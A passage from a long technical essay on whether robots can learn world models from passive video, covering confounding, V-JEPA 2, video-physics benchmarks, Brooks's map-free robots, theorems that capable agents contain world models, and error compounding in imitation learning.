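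Held found something similar in adults. People wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. Later studies found that people could sometimes adapt without moving themselves, and by the late 1970s most researchers thought that self-movement helped but wasn't essential. The psychologist Irving Rock argued that movement matters only because of the information it makes available. If so, a recording with the same information should work just as well. Gibson, whose school ties perception closely to action, agreed, writing that "passive movements should be sufficient". His wife Eleanor Gibson, who studied how infants learn to perceive, gave an animal's own movement a larger role.

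Some of that information never gets into a recording, however. In 2003 Mark Wexler showed people patterns of optic flow that more than one scene could have produced. What they saw depended on whether they had moved their own heads or an experimenter had moved them. The command to move is evidence about what caused the flow, and video doesn't contain that command.

### Why watching can mislead

Suppose a model learns from 200 clips of cars approaching a bend. Each clip shows whether the driver brakes and whether the car skids, but not whether the road is wet. The numbers below are invented.

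| | Drivers who brake | Drivers who don't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 80, of whom 16 skid (20%) | 20, of whom 10 skid (50%) |
| Dry road | 10, of whom 0 skid (0%) | 90, of whom 1 skids (1.1%) |
| What the clips show | 16 of 90 skid (17.8%) | 11 of 110 skid (10%) |
| If all 200 drivers did this | 10% | 25.6% |

The model will learn that cars that brake are more likely to skid, which is true of the clips. But drivers brake mostly because the road is wet, and braking makes a skid less likely on both wet and dry roads. If all 200 drivers braked, 20 of the 100 on wet roads would skid and none of the 100 on dry roads would. If nobody braked, about 51 would skid, nearly all on wet roads.

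The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates seeing somebody brake from making them brake. If $r$ is the state of the road, the two probabilities are

$$P(\text{skid} \mid \text{brake}) = \sum_r P(\text{skid} \mid \text{brake}, r)\, P(r \mid \text{brake})$$

$$P(\text{skid} \mid do(\text{brake})) = \sum_r P(\text{skid} \mid \text{brake}, r)\, P(r)$$

The two lines differ only in the last factor. Of the drivers who braked, 80 in 90 were on wet roads, so the upper line gives 0.2 × 80/90, or 17.8 per cent. Half of all the drivers were on wet roads, so the lower line gives 0.2 × 1/2, or 10 per cent.

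The model's forecasts stay accurate as long as people keep driving as they did in the clips, but they mislead a car that uses them to plan. Not braking goes with fewer skids in the clips, so the car stops braking and skids two and a half times as often as it would if it always braked. A million more clips of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. A car that could experiment would quickly find the right answer by braking at some bends and not at others, regardless of road conditions.

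A model that only watches can't see what an intervention does, and *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of the main arguments against learning physics from video. How much it matters depends on what the camera misses. Wet roads usually shine, for example, so a model that can see the shine can tell clips of wet roads from clips of dry ones. Many physical events, such as a ball falling after it rolls off a table, also don't involve anyone's choice.

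The layout of a scene is an even easier case. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist, argued in a 2023 talk at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab that a system without a body can infer a physical scene from images, and that a model learned by passive observation can be enough for any inference from visual data. This fits Gibson's point that only one layout could produce a given flow. But Soatto's claim is about inference and doesn't cover control problems, such as choosing whether to brake.

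Recording the actions doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Most robot data comes from human operators who can see more than the robot's camera. If an operator slows down after noticing a slippery floor, but the camera doesn't show that the floor is slippery, the robot's logs will have the same flaw as the clips. The data needs some actions that vary for reasons unrelated to what the camera misses.

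### Guessing the missing actions

The clips in the example at least show who brakes, but video of someone opening a jar doesn't record the motor commands she sent to her hands. One remedy is to train an inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings that do include the actions, then use it to label the actions in the rest.

In 2022, OpenAI trained a network to play the video game Minecraft using video from the web. Contractors first played for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keys and mouse movements, and a model learned to infer those actions from the video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the model can use the frames after an action as well as those before it. The model then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, and another network learned to play by imitating the labelled actions. The method suits Minecraft because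 every player has the same body and controls. Training robot policies on human video is harder because a human hand and a robot gripper don't match in this way.

When a video has no recorded actions, a model can create its own action labels, which researchers call latent actions. An encoder compresses the change between two successive frames into a very small code, and a decoder uses the earlier frame and the code to produce the later frame. Because the code is too small to hold a picture, the encoder learns to store whatever the decoder couldn't predict from the earlier frame. In gameplay video, this is often the player's action.

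Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the players' actions. It labelled the change between frames with one of eight codes, some of which came to stand for actions like moving left, moving right and jumping. A person could then play a generated scene by choosing codes. But the codes capture any change the decoder can't predict, including camera shake or another person walking into the shot. A robot also needs some recordings of its own movements to learn which of its commands goes with which code.

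These methods recover what was done, but not why. In the road example, they would show that the driver braked, which was already visible.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the best-known attempt to combine the two kinds of data. The researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of web video, then added less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. The design follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) proposed by LeCun, who is one of the researchers.

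In the web-video stage, the program hides patches of a clip, and the network has to predict a representation of the missing patches rather than their pixels. An encoder turns the visible patches into a representation, which is a list of numbers. A predictor then uses it to try to match the representation that a slowly updated copy of the encoder gives to the hidden patches. The idea is that the exact position of each leaf on a tree can't be predicted, so a network shouldn't have to draw them all. A network that predicts representations can leave out the leaves and still represent a ball flying past the tree. The slowly updated copy is there to keep the network from giving all clips the same representation, which would make every prediction perfect.

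Nearly all of the video came from YouTube and was filmed by onlookers. Even so, the network learned a lot about what people do. With a small classifier on top, it predicted what a cook would do one second later from video filmed from the cook's viewpoint, choosing among 3,568 possible actions. The right answer was among its top five predictions 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system.

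Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the network's predictions at this stage "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions". They therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on the robot video. The clips come from a public collection in which people steered Franka arms, a common laboratory robot, through tabletop tasks. For each frame, the data include seven numbers that describe the gripper's position, its orientation and how far open it is. An "action" is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor is a world model in the strict sense because it predicts the next representation from the current one and an action.

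To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The program tries 800 random actions in the model, keeps the ones that bring the predicted scene closest to the goal picture, samples again around those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the result, looks again and replans. The team tested it on arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot trajectories and then on the same collection of Franka data. The figures are percentages of 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

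| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

It is impressive that this works at all in a new room with no further training. But the numbers are rough, since the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. For the longer task, a person also gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, so it never had to plan the whole task.

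The system's other weaknesses come from information missing from the video. The camera often couldn't see the base of the arm, so the model couldn't tell which way "forward" was for the robot, and the team tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. In one test, the model's estimate of the best movement was in the right direction but about half as long as needed. Because the robot gets a new camera image after every step, an error like that only slows it down. The robot was already slow, taking 16 seconds per action and nearly five minutes to pick something up and put it down.

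The robot's encoder, which gives it a good description of what the camera sees, learned from web video, but the predictor of what an action will do learned from robot data alone. More video doesn't reliably mean better control. Assran and colleagues also trained Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that had learned from 20 million hours of video, on the same robot data, and in one laboratory it failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. But Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action, even with a tenth as many samples, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of its predictions from the time they take to compute.

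The model also never learns how to move the gripper. Its actions are changes in position that have already happened, and a separate controller turns a desired change into motor commands. The model therefore doesn't have to solve much of what the embodied camp considers hard, such as how firmly to hold the cup.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a successor to V-JEPA 2 that also keeps a video encoder frozen, but trains predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on about 2.87 million trajectories from 12 kinds of robot, compared with about 23,000 trajectories for V-JEPA 2. A small amount of robot data was enough to show that the approach works, but its developers evidently expect to gain from over a hundred times as much.

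### Do video models learn physical laws?

Video generators are a more direct test of what watching teaches, because they have to generate what happens next in full. *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) reports that Yilun Du, whose Harvard team built a robot model on internet video, thinks predicting video is closer to physics than predicting language is. But a model can produce a convincing clip by learning what usually happens, without learning any physical laws.

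Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this in 2024 in a simple simulated world whose laws they knew. Balls moved at constant speed, collided, or fell in a curve. The researchers gave video models the first few frames, enough to work out the speed, and had them generate the rest. The predictions were almost perfect when the balls' speeds and sizes were like those in training. When balls moved faster or slower than any in training, the errors were many times larger, and neither a bigger model nor more data fixed this.

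The mistakes suggested that the models were copying the most similar training clip. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. Another, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in video models generally and says that it limits how well they handle new tasks.

Kang and colleagues got more hopeful results when they tested new combinations of familiar objects. The share of generated videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67 to 10 per cent as the variety of combinations in training increased. This matters for household robots, which will mostly meet new combinations of familiar things and few things faster or heavier than anything on the web.

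Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses footage of 66 real experiments that the team staged and filmed twice from three angles. A model is given the start of a video and has to generate the next five seconds. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes. A model that has only learned how rows of dominoes usually fall will generate a video in which the whole row falls. The duck is a kind of intervention, because somebody put it there to break the pattern.

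The score measures how well the generated movement matches the real movement in place, timing and amount, and how closely the pixels agree. Two films of the same experiment never match exactly, so the team set the agreement between the two real takes at 100 per cent. The best of the eight models tested scored 29.5 per cent. A model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. Still, the models got some experiments right, which the team takes as a sign that some physics may be learnable from observation alone.

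That 29.5 per cent should be treated with a good deal of caution. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 test videos and found that 69 had unclear or wrong text prompts, and that 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment, some of which no model could have predicted. The original scoring method also added up results across the whole set before dividing by the real-video ceiling, so some experiments could never reach full marks and others could exceed them. After they corrected these faults, the ranking of six newer models, including OpenAI's Sora 2, changed noticeably. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46, roughly what you would get if four of the 15 possible pairs of models swapped order.

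A deeper problem with comparing a generated video to one real outcome is that several outcomes may be physically possible. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) introduced *Morpheus*, a benchmark that starts from 130 real videos and instead checks whether the generated motion obeys conservation laws. The models of the time also did poorly on this test, even with careful prompting. The survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) compares video models on several physics benchmarks and finds a clear gap between how fluent the videos look and how consistent their physics is. As recently as September 2026, *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) stated that these models learn basic physical common sense from large amounts of video but can hardly guarantee that everything they generate obeys physical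 laws.

A robot may not need that guarantee. People manage well enough even though they don't properly account for a disk's sideways acceleration. A robot that plans one step, looks and plans again needs a forecast that stays accurate for about a second. But the forecast has to include the effects of the robot's own actions, which these benchmarks mostly leave out.

### Animals that start by acting

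Pezzulo and colleagues criticise developers for starting with language when children start with action. A child has dropped and squeezed things before she learns the word "fragile", so she already has experiences to connect it to. Their argument rests largely on neuroscience findings about how brains represent space, objects and movement.

Pezzulo and colleagues' best example is navigation. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced points, like a coordinate system. Some of this activity appears before the animal has explored anywhere. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that the circuit is largely preset and that the animal lines it up with the outside world by moving around. The brain also seems to use the circuit for other things. When rats learned to hold down a lever while a tone changed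 pitch and let go at the right note, some of the same cells fired at particular pitches. Grid-like activity has also been found in people comparing fictional characters by competence and popularity.

Another example is the copy of a motor command that the brain sends to its own sensory areas. It lets an animal subtract the effects of its own movement from what it senses, so whatever is left must come from the world. A model trained on video has no such copy to subtract. This is probably their most useful example for engineers, because it is a specific signal that web data lacks and a robot can easily log.

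The navigation example gives Pezzulo and colleagues less support. If a rat's map is largely in place before it explores, the rat hasn't learned it by acting, and a critic could compare the preset circuit to a pretrained network that needs only a little practice to calibrate. Evolution did build the circuit by testing animals that acted, but that doesn't show that each robot has to start from scratch. Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and they allow that active and passive learners may end up with similar representations of some things, such as space.

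Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, go further than Pezzulo and colleagues, who want agents to get their world models in a better way. Rafiee and Sutton doubt that any internal model could replace the world, because the world is too large and changeable. They would have the agent stay in contact with it and keep learning. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its own actions bring. He and Banafsheh Rafiee draw on the enactive view that perceiving is a skill, which depends on knowing how your movements change what you sense. They don't reject prediction, and they list world models among the formal tools that capture part of the link between acting and perceiving.

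Rafiee and Sutton borrow the example of a system that has watched enough traffic lights to predict that red follows yellow, but whose predictions are no help when the light breaks or somebody needs to press the button to cross. They call this a difference in kind, not in accuracy. They are right about the braking clips, where no amount of watching would give the answer. Their claim is less convincing for the web as a whole, which has plenty of video of people pressing crossing buttons and of lights that have failed. When many people act for many different reasons, video of them already shows much of what an experiment would reveal.

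A computer can run a cleaner version of the kitten experiment because it can copy one learner's experience exactly. Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney did this in 2021 with agents that played Atari games. One agent learned by playing. A second agent of the same design learned from recordings of that play, including every action and reward, but never chose a move during training. When tested, the second agent usually played far worse. It tended to overrate moves that the first agent had seldom made, and it couldn't discover they were bad by trying them. Letting it generate even a modest share of the training data closed much of the gap.

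## Must a capable agent have a world model?

The trouble with learning a world model from video would matter less if an agent could act well without one. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in the 1980s that it could. His slogan was that "the world is its own best model", and *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) still cites it as the principle behind behaviour-based robotics. A stored copy of a room goes out of date when somebody moves a chair, but a robot can look at the room again.

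### Robots without a map

Most mobile robots of the time sensed their surroundings, updated a map, planned a route on it and only then moved. Brooks built control in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and worked by itself, and none of which held a map. His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors, and its bottom layer treated every nearby object as a force pushing the robot away. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody came close, then moved away without hitting anything. The next layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so, while the bottom layer still steered around obstacles. A third layer looked for distant places and headed for them, overriding the random wandering.

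Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected drinks cans from people's offices. One behaviour drove it towards anything that looked like a table, and another turned it to face anything that looked like a can. Neither sent a message to the arm, which began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would also take away a can that someone handed to it, because no part of the robot kept track of where cans were supposed to come from.

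Herbert was good at one errand. It had no way to use a request to fetch the can it passed two offices ago, and an engineer would have had to add new behaviours for every new errand. Modern policies trained without an explicit world model can do far more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept that these policies have largely supported Brooks's view, but they suspect that a policy with a wide enough range of abilities has also learned a world model.

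### Regulators and doorstops

An older argument that control always requires a model comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator, such as a heating system, responds to disturbances to control an outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, gave it the lowest entropy. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Its behaviour can therefore be written as a table that lists a response for each state, and they counted this table as a model.

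Conant and Ashby's proof establishes less than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claims. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof covers only the simplest regulators, and a needlessly complicated one could do just as well. The "model" is a table that lists a response for each state of the system. Richens and colleagues note that the response could be the same for every state, in which case the table contains no information about the system. The theorem also uses "good" in an odd sense, since a heating system that holds a room at a steady 40 degrees would count as good for making the temperature perfectly predictable.

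Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, but with a weaker idea of a model. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 24, and the room never drifts more than a degree past either limit. While the heating is on, the room must be between 19 and 24 degrees, and while it is off, between 20 and 25. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, which change in a consistent way as the thermostat switches. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can do this for any system that keeps things within acceptable limits.

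Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. The doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the positions in which it stays open. Virgo and colleagues accept this, call such a model trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. On their account, the model depends partly on an observer choosing to describe the system that way. The claim that a capable agent must have a model therefore still holds, but it can't settle whether a robot needs anything more than a doorstop has.

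### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues exclude cases like the doorstop by requiring the agent to do much more than keep one thing under control. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is a fixed number, $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities to within some error, which is a world model in the strict sense.

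A goal is a list of things to bring about in order, each of them now, at the next step or eventually. The length of the list is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A capable robot starts on whichever course is more likely to succeed, so its first move is evidence of which one that is.

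Richens and colleagues allow the agent to be imperfect. Its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 90 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

### Reading a probability off a robot's choices

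Suppose a robot's grip on a wet cup holds 70 per cent of the time, and you want to find this rate without watching it pick up the cup. You can give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then grip the cup ten times with at most $k$ successes, or press a red button and then grip it ten times with more than $k$ successes. It must use the same grip every time, so it can choose only the button. You repeat the offer with $k$ equal to 0, then 1, and so on.

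| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes (green) | Chance of more than $k$ successes (red) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent presses red until $k$ reaches 7, then switches to green. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of tries, which here gives 0.65.

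Now suppose the robot is a poor judge, with a failure rate of 0.5. It may press the worse button whenever that button's chance is at least half as good as the other's. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. But if you ask about a hundred tries instead of ten, the same poor judge has to switch between 68 and 72, which puts the estimate between 0.675 and 0.715. In general, the error is at most

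$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate. Ten tries make a goal of depth 21 and a hundred make one of depth 201, because each try involves getting back to the cup and then seeing what happens. For the poor judge, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.20 with ten tries and 0.065 with a hundred. The estimate improves if the agent is more competent or can handle deeper goals, and depth can make up for almost any amount of incompetence.

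Rare events are an exception in practice. If the grip held only once in a hundred tries, the error bound for the poor judge at depth 201 would be 0.014, larger than the probability itself. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. For a household robot, some of the events that matter most are rare, such as a pan of hot oil tipping over.

Agents with only immediate goals don't need a model. If the robot only has to have the cup in its hand at the next step, it needs to know which grip is better, but not how good either one is. It will choose the same grip whether the two hold 90 and 50 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could work out even a rough range for any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, attributes the weakness of the 1970 theorem to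 the same focus on immediate goals, since a constant response can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task takes several steps.

### How much does the theorem prove?

Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For the deepest goals tested, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 to 0.031 as the number of steps increased. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, each agent chose its actions by planning with an explicit model estimated from its own exploration. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent built to use one. It leaves open how often agents without a built-in model acquire one in practice.

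The goals in the proof are also unlike the tasks people usually give robots, because they specify how often an outcome should occur, such as dropping a cup at least three times in ten. An agent that can reliably choose between "at most seven" and "more than seven" has more or less answered a question about a probability, so a sceptic could say the theorem assumes most of what it proves. Part of the answer is that the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and an agent that could take on every goal would have to handle them too. But real agents can be very useful without being able to take on every goal.

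Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, a robot can be asked to bet either that its grip will hold several times in a row or that it will fail on a single attempt. If the grip holds 70 per cent of the time, three successes in a row have a 34 per cent chance, four have a 24 per cent chance, and a single failure has a 30 per cent chance. A perfect agent would bet on three successes rather than a failure, but would not bet on four. Those two choices place the probability that the grip holds between 0.68 and 0.72. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that choose at random some of the time, as long as their failure rate is below a half. An agent with a failure rate of a half could toss a coin for every choice, so its choices would reveal nothing about the probability.

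The same paper covers agents that can't see the whole state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first choice, and Cifuentes remarks that it only has to understand the arithmetic of which outcome is more likely. This works because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, even a perfect agent would need no model. It is an open question how much of the theorem holds for such goals when states don't all look the same. This matters for robots, which mostly have to judge success by what they can observe.

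Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the requirement of competence at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone will fall below any given standard at some deep enough goal, so results that assume competence at every goal don't apply to it. They instead test, for each action in each state, whether the agent's behaviour implies an accurate probability for that action. The accuracy also improves faster with depth than in the original theorem.

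In a maze of 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door where the agent's knowledge passed the test, and a pen and some paper where it didn't. The agent fetched the key and opened the door almost perfectly, but it often got stuck going in circles when it had to write on the paper. The test requires the true probability, or a very good estimate of it, so it is easier to run in a simulator than in a real kitchen. As in the earlier experiment, the agents planned with an explicit model.

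Nayebi lets the agent see only part of the world and requires only that it do well on average. Such an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot watches somebody put a cup in the left cupboard on half the days and the right one on the other half, and the doors are shut by the time it has to act, so the two scenes look identical. When the robot saw the cup go left, it is in the left cupboard 90 per cent of the time, and on the other days 10 per cent of the time. A robot that treats all days alike will be right half the time instead of 90 per cent. Any agent that does well must therefore distinguish the two histories. This holds only for differences that the tasks depend on, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem can prove that an agent must register a distinction its goals never test.

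In Richens and colleagues' proofs, someone tells the agent its task and recovers its world model by changing that task. An agent that isn't told its task has to work it out from experience, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that any knowledge of the world must then be in its memory.

### Maps in a blind agent's memory

Training can produce something like a model without anyone building one in. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a point a given distance and direction away inside a building. The agents could sense only their own movement. They were general-purpose neural networks with a memory but no component designed for making maps, and they learned by reinforcement learning. In buildings that were new to them, they reached the target about 95 per cent of the time.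 They followed walls, much as one of Brooks's robots might have, and drew on their memory of about 1,000 past steps.

To look for maps, the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory at the end of a run, without changing the agent. The floor plans matched the buildings better when the memory came from a trained agent than from an untrained one. The untrained agent was an important comparison because a network can learn what buildings are usually like and draw a plausible plan from almost nothing. In another test, the researchers gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which then took shortcuts on the same journey. The maps left out detours that the agent had made while exploring.

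A map isn't strictly a world model, because it records where things are and doesn't by itself predict what an action will do. But an agent that knows where the walls are and how its own steps move it has most of what it needs to predict a collision. The agents' blindness limits what the finding can show about sighted robots. The blind agents had to remember the room because they couldn't look at it again, as Brooks wanted robots to do. An agent that can see the doorway has less need of a map to get through it.

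### Built in, implicit or absent

An agent's world model can be a component that somebody designed, like the predictor that Assran and colleagues trained on robot data, or it can be implicit in the agent's policy. An agent may also have nothing that counts as a world model, as with Allen. Richens and colleagues offer a way to tell the last two cases apart, by checking whether you can recover accurate probabilities for the outcomes of many different actions from the agent's choices.

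The difference between a built-in model and an implicit one also has practical consequences. A railway clerk might have a list that gives, for every pair of stations, the next stop on the shortest route. You could reconstruct the network from the list, but the clerk can look up an entry without picturing the network. If a flood closes a line, a passenger with a map can find another way round, but the clerk's list still gives routes along the closed line. Richens and colleagues prove that capable agents have the information needed to reconstruct a world model, but they say they don't prove that an agent uses it to plan.

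What an agent needs to know depends on whether its surroundings change or only its goals. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide range of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model of them. Adapting to new goals in a fixed world requires less knowledge. Nayebi shows that even perfect choices across the goals in the proof reveal only the effects of actions, not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, knowing that two grips each fail 30 per cent of the time doesn't tell you whether a cup that slipped from one would have slipped from the other.

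Richens and colleagues conclude that their theorem removes a key motivation for training agents without a world model, because learning one is unavoidable. This inference needs further evidence, because if a policy acquires an implicit model whenever its tasks demand one, that could equally be a reason not to build one in. The better argument for building in an explicit model is that you can inspect it, plan with it and correct it.

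### What is left of direct perception

On the weak reading of Gibson, an animal can act on the quantity its task requires without first reconstructing the scene. Very little in the theorem conflicts with this. The theorem's method recovers a model by comparing an agent's choices across many goals, and a fielder who can only catch fly balls has just one. She can follow the steady-climb rule without having a model that anyone could recover. If she can also decide whether to run for the ball or leave it to a teammate, throw to whichever base gives the best chance of an out, and plan the rest of the inning, she must know a good deal about what her actions lead to, though she could still follow the rule while she runs.

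The theorem fits Gibson's vocabulary quite well, because its probabilities concern the agent's own actions, and seeing that a step is climbable means knowing that climbing it will probably work. Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues make this connection explicit in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). They define an affordance as a situation paired with an action that is likely to have its intended result there. Picking up a block is an affordance when the hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. They prove that an agent that can carry out its basic intentions across many tasks must have a partial world model covering those pairings, though it need not model the rest.

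In simulated tabletop tasks, a robot that used language models to identify affordances and predict the results of actions earned higher rewards than one that searched with a full world model. However, when a robot stacking three blocks had a perfect simulator but poor estimates of which actions were possible, its planning failed badly.

The strong reading is harder to defend, because it denies that perception depends on memory, and the robot in front of the closed cupboards needs memory. Opening a door to look won't replace memory if the robot has time to open only one.

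This result supports the claim by advocates of world models that an agent with a wide range of goals needs to predict, so copying Herbert won't be enough. But the agent needs to predict the effects of its own actions, which web data leaves out because it consists of other people's recordings.

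## Do robots act better with a world model or without one?

An agent that can meet many goals must have learned a lot about the effects of its actions, but it may never need to make predictions while it acts. Engineers can have a robot forecast the next second or so before it moves, or they can link its sensors to its motors and let it react. In 2026 several teams compared these designs on the same tasks. With either design, a learned policy makes small mistakes, and each one changes what the robot sees next.

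### How small mistakes grow

Most current robot policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and a network learns to produce the same actions from the same camera images. Suppose the network gets 1 step in 100 wrong in situations the operators showed it, and the task takes 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, an average run would contain one mistake. But a mistake puts the hand somewhere the operators never put it, where the policy has no examples to copy, so another mistake becomes more likely.

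If a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task and never recovers from its first one, about 37 steps go wrong on average. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a general bound in 2010, which says that for an error rate $\epsilon$ and a task of $H$ steps, the extra loss can be as high as $\epsilon H^2$ (100 here), compared with $\epsilon H$ (1 here) if mistakes don't spread. The bound is loose in this example because it allows every step to go wrong, but it quadruples when the task gets twice as long.

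Feedback helps only if the policy responds correctly to what it observes. The fielder's steady-climb rule works from anywhere on the field because it is based on geometry, whereas an imitator has learned only what to do in the situations its teachers encountered. One remedy, which Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published in 2011, is to run the policy, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and train it again on the answers. This works well but takes a lot of the expert's time.

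Robots also have the difficulty that they can copy a joint angle only approximately, whereas a chess program can copy a master's move exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For illustration, an error that grew by 5 per cent per step would turn 1 millimetre into 13 centimetres after 100 steps. The result holds even if the expert is smooth and consistent and the system is stable, so that the effect of a nudge would die away by itself. It covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a simple policy, which roughly means a smooth function of the current state with at most some fixed random noise.

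The proof uses two systems that look alike in the recordings. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system but would destabilize the other. The learner can't tell which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate the expert, and copying the corrections may make the system less stable.

The argument depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with this knowledge could avoid the problem, though perhaps only with a great deal of computing. This is a good argument for a world model in the strict sense, but there are simpler remedies. The problem goes away if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complicated policies can also help, such as a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several steps. In a simulated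 system that the researchers designed to be difficult, a diffusion policy drifted less than a simple imitator, and it did better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Even so, every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands, because the system settled down on its own.

### Action chunks and delay

Engineers call such a run of actions a chunk. The policy produces the whole chunk from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of it before acting on a new observation. Chunks reduce the number of decisions, which gives the policy fewer chances to drift, but the main practical reason for using them is speed. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, report that a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute its output, while the controllers in the joints need a new target at least 50 times a second. A chunk of half a second to two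 seconds keeps the robot moving while the policy computes the next one.

Within a chunk, control is open-loop. Suppose a robot reaches for a parcel on a conveyor belt moving at 0.3 metres per second. If it aims at the parcel's position and then moves for half a second without looking, its hand ends up 15 centimetres behind. A policy could allow for the belt if it knew the speed, but many policies get only the current picture, which doesn't show speed. Even a policy that knew the speed would miss if the belt slowed down halfway through the chunk.

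If something bumps the arm during an action chunk, only the joint controllers respond. Most learned policies output positions, and the controllers push harder the further the arm is from its target. Zhang and Deng point out that such a controller can't distinguish a surface it should press from an obstacle, so it pushes against both until something gives way or the controller reaches its limit.

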